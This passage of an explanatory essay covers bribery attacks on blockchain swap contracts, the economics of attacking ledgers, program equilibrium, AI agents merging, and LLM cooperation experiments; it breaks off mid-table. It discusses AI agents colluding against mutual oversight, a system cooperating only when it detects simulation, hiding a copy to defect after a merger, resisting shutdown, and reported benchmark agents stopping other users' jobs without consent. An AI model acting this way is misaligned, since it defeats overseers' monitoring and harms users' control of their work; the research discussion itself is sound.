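4. Bob reads the secret there and uses it to take the red coins.

If Alice never claims Bob's blue coins, both get their own coins back. She can't take his coins without giving him the number he needs to take her red ones, even if someone bribes her. The gap between the deadlines gives Bob time to use that number. If both contracts expired at noon on Tuesday, Alice could claim the blue coins at 11:59 and take back the red ones a minute later, before he had time to act.

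Bob still has to watch the blue ledger and get his own claim onto the red one by Wednesday. If his computer is off for that day, Alice can end up with everything.

### Walking away

Alice can still abandon the swap. Mazumdar (2022), in *Towards faster settlement in HTLC-based Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps*, compares her position to holding an American call option without paying for it. Such an option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy something at a fixed price any time before a deadline.

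Suppose all the coins are worth $1 on Monday, and the red ones keep that value. By Tuesday, the 100 blue coins are equally likely to be worth $110 or $90. If Alice had to complete the swap, she would gain or lose $10, for an average of $0. Because she can wait, she completes it at $110 and abandons it at $90, so her average gain is half of $10, or $5. Bob loses that $5 on average, because he gives up his coins when they have risen and keeps them when they have fallen. If the price could move by $20 either way, the option would be worth $10.

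Bob can also walk away by not locking his blue coins after Alice has locked her red ones, which leaves hers stuck until Wednesday. Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs*, find that either side may withdraw as prices move. In one version of their model, swaps succeed more often if the two sides can adjust the exchange rate during the swap.

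Alice could pay Bob $5 in advance for the option, which would make the deal fair on average but wouldn't stop her from leaving. A deposit that she forfeits by leaving might stop her. With a $12 deposit, she would complete the swap if the blue coins fell to $90, because completing it would cost her only $10. If they fell to $80, she would forfeit the deposit and leave. Shorter deadlines also help because prices have less time to move. Mazumdar proposes a swap that settles faster.

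### Bribing the block producers

Block producers choose which transactions to include, so Alice has another way to keep both sets of coins. After taking the blue coins on Tuesday, she can pay the red ledger's producers to leave out Bob's claim until Wednesday noon and then collect her refund.

Tsabary and colleagues show that she can do this with an ordinary transaction fee. Suppose each block has room for one transaction, Bob's claim offers a fee of 20 cents, and other transactions offer 10. Alice publishes a refund transaction that becomes valid at the deadline and offers a fee of *b* dollars. A producer who creates a share λ of all blocks can take Bob's 20 cents now. Or he can take 10 cents from someone else and keep a chance λ of earning *b* instead of 10 cents once the deadline passes. Waiting pays if

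λ(*b* − 0.10) > 0.20 − 0.10.

A producer with 1% of the blocks will wait if *b* is more than $10.10, and larger producers will wait for less. Alice pays about $10 and gets back coins worth $100.

A longer deadline doesn't make the bribe more expensive. If every producer would leave out Bob's claim in the last block before the deadline, a producer one block earlier faces the same choice, and so on back to the start. This assumes that producers all think ahead and know one another's incentives. Bob could protect himself by offering a fee of about $1.10, because Alice would then have to offer more than the coins are worth. But many people evidently offer too little. Tsabary and colleagues found contracts on the Bitcoin and Ethereum networks where a bribe of a few dollars could have secured tens of thousands, including one where $2 could have secured over $25,000. Bitcoin's standard software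 didn't take later blocks into account in this way, but the researchers needed only about 150 lines of code to add this.

Their remedy, MAD-HTLC, offers the producers more than the bribe. Alice has a second secret, which she must publish to get her refund, and anyone who knows both secrets can take the deposit. If she asks for a refund after Bob has tried to claim, both secrets are public and a producer can take the 100 coins. She also puts up collateral, which a producer can seize in the same way. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, because Bob loses his coins as well.

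Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues (2023), in *He-HTLC*, found that this reward creates a new bribe in the opposite direction. With collateral of 20 red coins, and ignoring fees, the red coins might end up as follows:

| | Bob | Alice | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice lets Bob's claim through** | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| **Alice asks for a refund anyway** | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| **A producer buys Alice's secret for 21** | 0 | 21 | 99 |

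In the bottom row, Alice and the producer both do better than if they had been honest, and Bob loses. Alice and the producer don't have to trust each other. Alice can use the kind of sealed chip that makes Dark DAOs possible to prove that a hidden transaction contains her secret. The producer then puts the transaction's hash into a block that also pays her the 21 coins, and the block becomes valid only when she reveals the transaction.

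Large collateral can stop the simplest version of this deal, because the producer who seizes the deposit early may not be the one who seizes the collateral after the deadline. But Alice and the producers can delay Bob's claim until someone can seize both in one block, and then even large collateral doesn't protect him.

In He-HTLC, the repaired version, producers can seize only an amount equal to the collateral. A producer who gets 20 coins can't profitably pay Alice more than the 20 she would have got back anyway. This alone would make ordinary bribery attractive again, since Alice's refund is worth much more than the producers can seize. She therefore has to publish her secret several blocks before she can collect. During that time, every producer has a chance to seize the collateral, and she must outbid it each time. Decentralized Thoughts (2022) gives the condition for deterring her as

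*C* > *D*/(*k* − 1),

where *C* is the collateral, *D* is the deposit and *k* is the number of different producers outside her deal who create blocks during the wait. With a deposit of 100 and collateral of 20, *k* has to be at least seven. The collateral also can't be larger than the deposit, or Bob and a producer might have a reason to provoke a seizure.

A swap needs two such contracts, but Chung, Masserova and colleagues show in *Rapidash* that joining two safe exchanges can produce an unsafe swap. They design the swap as a whole instead. Their design burns most of a cheater's money rather than giving it to block producers. No coalition of one trader and some of the producers can gain by cheating, even with binding side contracts, unless it controls all block production.

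That result assumes both traders still want the swap and nobody outside it offers them money. In *Fairness in the Wild* (2025), the same researchers acknowledge that outside rewards or bribes can undo the equilibrium. They propose a new protocol that protects honest traders as long as such incentives stay below a set bound.

### Quitting at a price

Other designers let people quit but charge them for it. Bentov and Kumaresan (2014), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, start from Cleve's theorem and propose that anyone who leaves after seeing the result pay a penalty fixed in advance. Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues (2013), in *Fair Two-Party Computations via Bitcoin Deposits*, use deposits for the same purpose.

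Suppose Alice and Bob bet $10 on the coin toss described earlier. Alice deposits $15, which goes to Bob if she fails to send the key by a deadline. If she sees that she has lost, she can send the key and lose $10, or stay silent and lose $15. Bob gets $5 more if she stays silent. But the result may matter to someone else, who could keep it secret by paying Alice more than $5.

Bentov and Kumaresan build their protocols from a step called "claim-or-refund". The recipient can claim a payment by revealing something before a deadline. Otherwise, the money goes back to the sender. Each half of the red and blue swap works this way. Alice can take Bob's coins in the swap only by publishing the secret, but in the coin toss she sees the result before she has to reveal anything, so only the penalty gives her a reason to continue. The method also works for lotteries and for calculations among larger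 groups, even when most members are dishonest.

A penalty has to fall on the right person, which is easy in the coin toss because only Alice can withhold the key. But Mochizuki, Abe and Suzuki (2026) point out in *Accountable Fair Exchange Protocols on Blockchain* that FairSwap and another well-known protocol for selling digital goods can't identify who caused a failed exchange.

### What it costs to corrupt the ledger

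Swaps and penalties both depend on a ledger that records valid claims in time and doesn't erase them. On Bitcoin, miners compete to add blocks by performing calculations, a system called proof of work. Someone with most of the computing power can replace recent blocks and spend the same coins twice. In the swap, if Alice had most of the computing power on the red ledger, she could erase Bob's claim and collect her refund.

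The network pays miners to make this expensive. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, works out how much it has to pay. Suppose *N* machines each cost *c* to run for the time it takes to add a block, and the network pays *P* per block. Competition among miners brings their total costs up to the payment, so *Nc* = *P*. An attacker needs slightly more machines than the honest miners have, so an attack lasting *t* blocks costs about *tNc*, or *tP*. To deter an attack worth *V*, the network needs

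*tP* > *V*.

Bitcoin's miners have recently earned about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day. By this reckoning, a day-long attack would cost about $36 million, and protecting ten times as much value would require paying miners ten times as much every day. The true cost of an attack might be much lower, because the attacker also collects the payments for the blocks it adds. Budish finds that, under ideal conditions, these payments cancel the cost entirely.

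He compares the system to a bank that relies only on having enough guards at the door. An ordinary bank can also call the police, who protect many banks at once, and robbers fear prison. He calculates that if blockchains took over a large enough part of global finance, securing them could cost more than the world's GDP. Making the miners' calculations useful for something else doesn't remove the problem. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) finds that the cost of a majority attack in equilibrium is still proportional to the payment for blocks.

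An attack becomes perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive if the attacker also loses the machines or coins it used. Budish thinks this may explain why nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin or Ethereum on a large scale. If an attack destroyed confidence in the currency, mining machines could lose their value, including those of honest owners. Ethereum tries to punish only validators that break the rules. Since September 2022 it has used proof of stake, in which validators lock up coins and vote on blocks. The protocol can confiscate the coins of a validator that signs two conflicting blocks, a penalty called slashing.

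*STAKESURE* (2024) argues that slashing raises the price of bribing validators to a third of all the locked coins, because an attack needs validators holding that share to break the rules. With about $115 billion locked in 2025, that would be more than $38 billion. But an attacker may not need validators to do anything that gets them slashed. In *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025) built a contract that pays validators to vote against a block that has just appeared. They calculate that bribes totalling less than 0.09 ether, about $334, could remove one recent block.

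The price is so low because each bribe only has to replace the small reward for one correct vote. The briber must also be due to propose the next two blocks, and enough validators must be willing to take money. By the paper's formula, if the briber has 10% of the locked coins, validators holding about 48% of the rest must be willing. The attack can't reverse blocks that Ethereum has already made final, but it could still hurt a trader whose claim was in the removed block if the deadline passed before another block included the claim.

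*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) shows that if honest participants may go offline without warning, no protocol can both make rewriting history costly for an attacker who controls half the resources and avoid harming honest users. Suppose two equal groups each produce their own history, and one of them has been hiding its messages. Someone who arrives later can't tell which group that was, so any rule that punishes the guilty group would punish the innocent one if their roles were reversed.

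If messages can be delayed indefinitely, an attacker with a third of the resources can escape punishment by selling its coins before anyone notices the conflict. Budish and colleagues construct a proof-of-stake protocol that punishes only attackers, provided the attackers control less than two-thirds of the locked coins. The protocol requires honest validators to stay online and messages to arrive within a known time, which may be days or weeks during an attack.

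A coalition large enough to control the ledger can also block its own punishment, since slashing takes effect only when a block records it. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that uses this and lets validators look for accomplices without risking their coins. Willing validators sign up through a smart contract, and signing up isn't an offence under the usual slashing rule. If too few join by the deadline, nothing happens. If enough join, they sign conflicting blocks, leave out every transaction that would slash them and withdraw their coins.

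Joining the coalition is an equilibrium for self-interested validators, however small the gain from the attack and however large their deposits. Rewards for informers don't break up the coalition if each member first puts down a second deposit that covers whatever they could earn by reporting the others. The model leaves out any fall in the coin's price after an attack, which might deter validators who own a lot of the coin. The attack also requires a larger coalition than producing conflicting blocks does.

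Chung and Liu-Zhang limit their result to automatic slashing. The coalition doesn't control the courts or users who move to a copy of the ledger, as Steem's users did. Such outside enforcement may be the only effective remedy after the attack.

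## Programs that read each other and agents that merge

Traders who use a smart contract can read its code before they lock up any money. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) goes further, studying players who leave the whole decision to programs that can read each other's code before acting.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose two people must each decide whether to open some disk space to the public. Each would rather use the other's space and keep their own closed, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Instead of choosing directly, each submits a program to a computer that runs both. Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

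With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 3 each. If A submits a different program, B's program detects the difference and defects, so A gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. If only one player switches programs, that player can't gain, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. The players still meet only once, and defecting is still dominant in the original table, but A can no longer change its own move while B's stays the same, because B's program responds to A's program.

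The arrangement is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect on each other if one contains an extra comment, which has no effect on what the code does, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of these programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but it would cover only programs that somebody had already checked.

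### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison with a search for a proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its logical system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects on it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without hints, and all of them got it wrong at first. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof of cooperation to Vladimir Slepnev. Let *S* be the statement that both programs cooperate.

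1. By its code, each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
2. A proof of *S* would also prove that each program cooperates, so by step 1 both would cooperate. Therefore, if *S* is provable, *S* is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code alone, so the logical system the programs use can prove it too.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*.
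5. A proof of *S* therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The fourth step is the surprising one. To prove Löb's theorem, logicians construct a sentence *L* that means "if *L* is provable, then *S* is true". Suppose *L* is provable. Then the system can also prove that *L* is provable, and from these two it can prove *S*. By step 2, *S* is true. So if *L* is provable, *S* is true, which is what *L* means. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves *L*, and *S* follows.

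The result depends on which proof the programs search for. Suppose instead that each program cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. The same argument, with *S* now meaning that both defect, shows that they both defect.

A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and showed that two of them cooperate if the limit is high enough, even if their code and programming languages differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since put results of this kind into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

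FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator. This benefits PrudentBot's owner, but a designer who wants cooperation might prefer FairBot.

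### Cooperating by simulation

Proofs are a poor fit for many AI systems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both try this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

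Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by giving the program a small chance, say 10%, of cooperating without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If the opponent works the same way, each simulation may start another, but the chain has only ten programs on average. The last one cooperates, so the others do too. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

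A program that always defects would get 5 from this opponent one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time. It would average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, below the 3 it could get by cooperating.

With three players, each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more, so the simulations multiply faster than the random stops can end them. Cooper and colleagues have each program draw a number of rounds first and start every simulation at an earlier round, which guarantees that the process ends. This works best if all the programs can see the same random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve everything that Tennenholtz's copy test can.

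The method also assumes that a program acts the same way in a simulation as in the real game. In Cooper and colleagues' design, simulated programs can't detect that they are in a simulation. An AI system that could detect this might cooperate only in simulations.

### Equilibria that nobody should want

People can also make commitments of this kind without computers. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards tough ones. Hiring a flexible lawyer is a dominant strategy for each spouse, so both do, and their lawyers cooperate.

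Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-player game with finitely many moves, some set of commitment devices can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its guaranteed minimum. This minimum is the most a player can get when the other player does everything possible to limit that player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player can always defect. The theorem resembles an older one about repeated games, but here the players meet only once. They can also decline to commit and play the original game.

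In the construction, each player submits three things: a proposed agreement that gives a probability for each combination of moves, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two proposals match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the remaining fraction to draw a combination. The draw is fair as long as at least one player picks its number at random. Cleve's theorem about coin tosses doesn't apply, because both players submit their numbers before either sees the other's. If the proposals differ, both players use their fallback moves, which each chooses to hold the other to its minimum payoff.

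All of the following agreements can be equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Agreement | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 |
| **B cooperates, A defects half the time** | 4 | 1.5 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 |

B would prefer the first agreement, but if A has committed to the second, B gets 1.5 by accepting it and 1 by refusing. The theorem doesn't determine which agreement the players should choose. Kalai and colleagues think players would need to talk beforehand to have much chance of submitting the same one. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that credible commitments can make agreements more stable, but can also make threats more effective.

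An agreement can also be good for both players and bad for everyone else. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a shop that advertises a product for $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. If its only rival makes the same promise, neither can win customers by undercutting, because the other's price falls automatically. Such promises can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. This is the same antitrust problem as in the first section, but here the sellers need no secret meeting or side payment.

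Duclaux and colleagues have the same worry about AI agents that check one another's work. If each agent is tempted to report the other but both do better when both keep quiet, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is collusion. The researchers studied programs that get only partial information about their opponents, such as which family of models an opponent belongs to. In their experiments, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when the programs could learn more about each other. Cooperation also became more common in a simulated population where successful programs spread. A designer who wants AI agents to report one another may therefore want to limit what they can learn about each other.

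### What a bribe can still buy

A player can still submit a program that always defects. With the copy test, A refrains only because B's program would defect in return, reducing A's payoff from 3 to 1. Any bribe above 2 is enough to make A defect. An outsider who wants cooperation to fail only has to bribe A, since B's program responds to A's by defecting too. With Oesterheld's program and a 10% chance of unconditional cooperation, the bribe only has to exceed 1.6.

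Bribing the players has no effect once their programs are running and can't be replaced. A program that has found an exact copy of itself will cooperate whatever its owner now wants. FairBot's owner is also protected regardless of the payoffs, because no bribe to the other player can make FairBot cooperate with a defector. Letting programs read each other can make it impossible to exploit a careful player, though players can still defect.

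The equilibrium ensures only that no player gains by switching programs alone. Tennenholtz extended the copy test to any number of players by having everyone else punish whoever submits a different program, but two who switch together may escape punishment. In Buterin's game, where any two of three players can seize a prize, A and B can submit programs that divide it between them, and C's program can't stop them. Barasz and colleagues point to later work by Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz on dilemmas with many players, where cooperation can also withstand coalitions.

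### Showing which program is running

All of this assumes that the program a player shows is the one that will act. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) points out that many methods for getting AI agents to cooperate need proof of this. An agent's owner may not want to publish its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and might show them only to a trusted mediator. But the mediator can take a bribe to misreport them, and no single agent would have the evidence to expose it.

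Cryptography can reduce the need for a mediator. An agent can attach a short proof that a particular program produced its output, without revealing the program's private details. According to Sun and colleagues, such methods could handle networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in 2023, but made them run 10 to 20 times slower. The sealed chips that make Dark DAOs possible can also prove which program is running, if everyone trusts the manufacturer.

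Most systems in use at the time relied on monitoring and penalties instead. Sun and colleagues warn that these are inadequate where cheating occasionally pays enormously, and mention incidents in which attackers exploited unequal payoffs, causing $20 million in losses.

They favour commitment devices that no single party controls, such as those on blockchains, but show that some participants can still read others' commitments before they take effect. A trader's transaction is a small program that commits the trader to a move. The block producer can read it, simulate the result and insert its own transaction just before or after it. Traders call the resulting profit maximal extractable value. In Tennenholtz's model both programs read each other, whereas here only the block producer can read the other side's move in advance.

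A reliable check also covers only what the program controls. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs doesn't necessarily carry out the moves they choose. In the disk example, A's program might choose to share the space, and A could then unplug the disk. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses AI systems that redesign themselves so that others can read them. Even then, it would take substantial resources to make sure that a system hadn't secretly changed something in its surroundings before the inspection. According to the post, opaque systems trained in large, complex environments also probably won't understand one another well enough to cooperate this way.

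Players may also have private information that their programs don't reveal. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* observes that work on program equilibrium had neglected such information. It proposes devices that disclose it only under agreed conditions, and proves that under certain assumptions these devices can lead to efficient outcomes without a mediator.

### Merging into one agent

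Two players can't defect on each other if they become one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two ways for companies to cooperate, trading and merging. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities because neither has all of the other's information. Merging avoids some of these problems but worsens others, such as the difficulty of getting managers to serve the owners. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, and that two AIs could create a third to act for both.

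He returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he expects AIs to cooperate much more easily than people can. One way would be to combine their utility functions, which score each outcome by how much an agent wants it.

Merging would help most where nobody can enforce an agreement. Suppose A has a 90% chance of beating B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. Both would save money by settling the dispute with a ten-sided die at the same odds. But if A lost the roll, it could start the war anyway, so B has little reason to agree. If A and B had already merged, neither would have a separate army to start the war with.

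The two AIs might merge in stages. They would agree on a design for a successor, build it where both could watch, move their resources to it gradually, and then shut down. The gradual transfer limits what either could gain by stopping early, just as extra rounds did in the coin toss.

They would first have to agree on the successor's goal. Suppose it makes both moves in the prisoner's dilemma and maximises

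*w* × (A's payoff) + (1 − *w*) × (B's payoff),

where *w* is the weight it gives to A. Mutual cooperation scores 3 whatever the weight is. Defecting for A while cooperating for B scores 5*w*, which is higher if *w* is above 0.6. With a weight of 0.7, the successor would give A 5 and B nothing, although B could have had at least 1 by staying separate. No agent has broken the agreement, but B is as badly off as if A had defected.

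B therefore has to bargain over the weight, and no one has a generally accepted way to choose a fair weight or to tell hard bargaining from extortion. Each AI also has a reason to misreport its utility function, as the stamp dealers had to overbid in their knockout. Some goals may be impossible to combine. For example, an AI that lets people shut it down or change it can't easily merge with one that doesn't, because the successor either accepts such control or resists it.

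Each AI would also have to check that the successor had the agreed goal, which is at least as hard as checking which program an opponent is running. An AI that can prove its good faith may also be able to fake the proof. And neither AI can tell, by watching the successor being built, what the other has kept elsewhere. If A hides some money or a copy of itself, there are two players again, and the hidden one can defect. I think this is the most serious objection, because the merger makes defection impossible only if nothing is left outside it.

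### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote the programs in these games by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could understand and write them. To test understanding, they showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled all the names. Newer models may well do better, but unlike FairBot, a player that relies on predictions can still cooperate with a defector by mistake.

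The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped. Each program could read its opponent's code, and after every match the models could study that code and rewrite their own.

The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. In simulations that used these payoffs and let successful types spread through a population, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the plain payoff maximisers always won.

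These results provide little evidence about whether reading code produces cooperation. Each match lasted ten rounds, and strategies such as tit for tat can sustain cooperation in repeated games without reading the opponent's code. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon settled on simple programs that responded to earlier moves.

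Other researchers have looked for substitutes for exact code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of one another's strategies. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity, a looser version of Tennenholtz's copy test, can lead language models to cooperate.

### One agent for everyone or one each

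Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent, called a coordinator, that served everyone. The coordinator resembles a merged agent, although the researchers supplied it and no agents had to negotiate its goal. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings with shared resources. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got these results in three of them when agents in the team could message each other:

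| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared computing budget** | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| **Queue for merging code before a deadline** | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| **Urgent appointments at a full clinic** | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

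Much of the gap came from poor coordination rather than from agents pursuing their own users' interests at the group's expense. With the shared computing budget, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. But OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, averaging between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Whether such interference counts as defection depends on whether the designer wants the most valuable work done or wants users to keep control of their own jobs.

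Teams sometimes did better than the coordinator once they had suitable instructions. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending a call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. This shows that separate agents can work well together without merging, though not that a team is better, because the coordinator didn't get these instructions.

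The personal assistants had a different problem. Other agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed it before receiving the request. Paliskara and colleagues tried a form of regimentation, blocking checkout until the agent had read all its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 cases with this block, the team honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% without it. Written rules against checking out early or overriding other agents also helped the Claude teams, but the agents still sometimes overrode one another.

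## Language-model agents bound by contracts and mediators

AI agents that can't read each other's programs can still cooperate if an outside mechanism makes cooperation in their interest. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such mechanisms using language models. All four leave every original move available, so an agent can always defect. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote contracts that a program enforced, sometimes by changing an agent's move, but they could still defect in ways the program couldn't detect.

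### Four reasons to cooperate

Tewolde and colleagues used four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. One is a prisoner's dilemma with milder payoffs than those in the first section:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both get that price. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other seller gets the lower price minus $2. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until both name $2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players can each put one unit into a pot, which grows by half before all three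 share it equally.

In the first mechanism, repetition, the same agents keep playing, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. An agent that defects first gains 1 in that round but loses 1 in every later round, and there are four later rounds on average. In the second mechanism, reputation, each agent gets a new partner every round and sees how that partner has behaved before.

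A mediator is a third party that follows a public rule to play on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied mediators in 2009. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, and defects for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other gets 2 by also delegating, but only 1 by staying out and defecting, because the mediator then defects too. The last mechanism is a contract that sets payments between the agents according to their moves.

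Tewolde and colleagues prove the same theorem for all four mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, then under each mechanism the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the players' plans are still best responses at every later point in the game, so nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out. In each proof, the players aim for the better outcome and go back to the old equilibrium if the arrangement breaks down. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma above, repetition works with any chance over 50%.

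A mediator can sometimes withstand collusion as well. In the public goods game, each player gets 1.5 if all three contribute and 1 if nobody does. Suppose the mediator contributes only if all three delegate. If two players agree to refuse, the mediator contributes nothing for the third, and the two get 2 between them whatever they do. They would get 3 between them by delegating, so no side payment between them can make refusing worthwhile.

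But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of these mechanisms. If A expects B to defect in every round whatever A does, A does best by defecting too. If A expects B to reject any contract, A's signature makes no difference, because a contract takes effect only if everyone signs. If B avoids the mediator and defects, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects.

Still, A ends up no worse off for trying a good contract or mediator if B doesn't join. Under repetition, by contrast, an agent that cooperates first with a defector gets a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

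### A payment contract in numbers

Suppose A and B sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2. The prisoner's dilemma becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. If both cooperate, neither pays, and if both defect, the two payments cancel out.

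The contract works like the fine in the first section, except that the victim receives the money. An outsider can still get A to defect with a bribe of more than 1. B then gets 0 from the game and 2 from A, the same total as if A had cooperated, so the briber pays for all the damage.

Raising the payment to 100 would raise the necessary bribe to more than 99, but only once A has signed. Before A signs, the outsider can pay A to refuse. If A refuses, both agents defect and A gets 1 instead of 2, so a bribe of more than 1 is enough, however large the contract's payment. Che and Kim's auction had a similar weakness, because it assumed that suppliers would sign up before they could collude.

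Requiring both players to sign does have an advantage. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005), who showed that side payments may not bring cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma if each player can commit to them alone. This can happen with the payoffs from the first section, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0.

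Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2.5 for cooperating. If both promises stand, cooperating is dominant, the payments cancel out and each player gets 3. But A can do better with different promises. It promises to return B's 2.5, which cancels B's offer, and to pay B 1.1 for cooperating while A defects. A now does best by defecting. B gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates, and A gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9.

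B could do the same. Each player can get almost 4 this way, whatever the other has promised, but the two can't get more than 6 between them, so mutual cooperation at 3 each is unstable.

The trick benefits A only if exploiting B yields a high enough payoff. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the dilemma, A would have to give B more than 1 out of a payoff of 3, which would leave A with less than the 2 it gets from cooperating. A contract that needs both signatures blocks the trick in either version, because B can refuse A's new terms.

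### What six models did

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told every model to maximise its own points. In the mediator and contract tests, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one.

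In the results below, 0% is the payoff from universal defection and 100% the payoff from full cooperation, averaged over the four games. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal numbers of each model | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners' histories** | 23% | Not tested |
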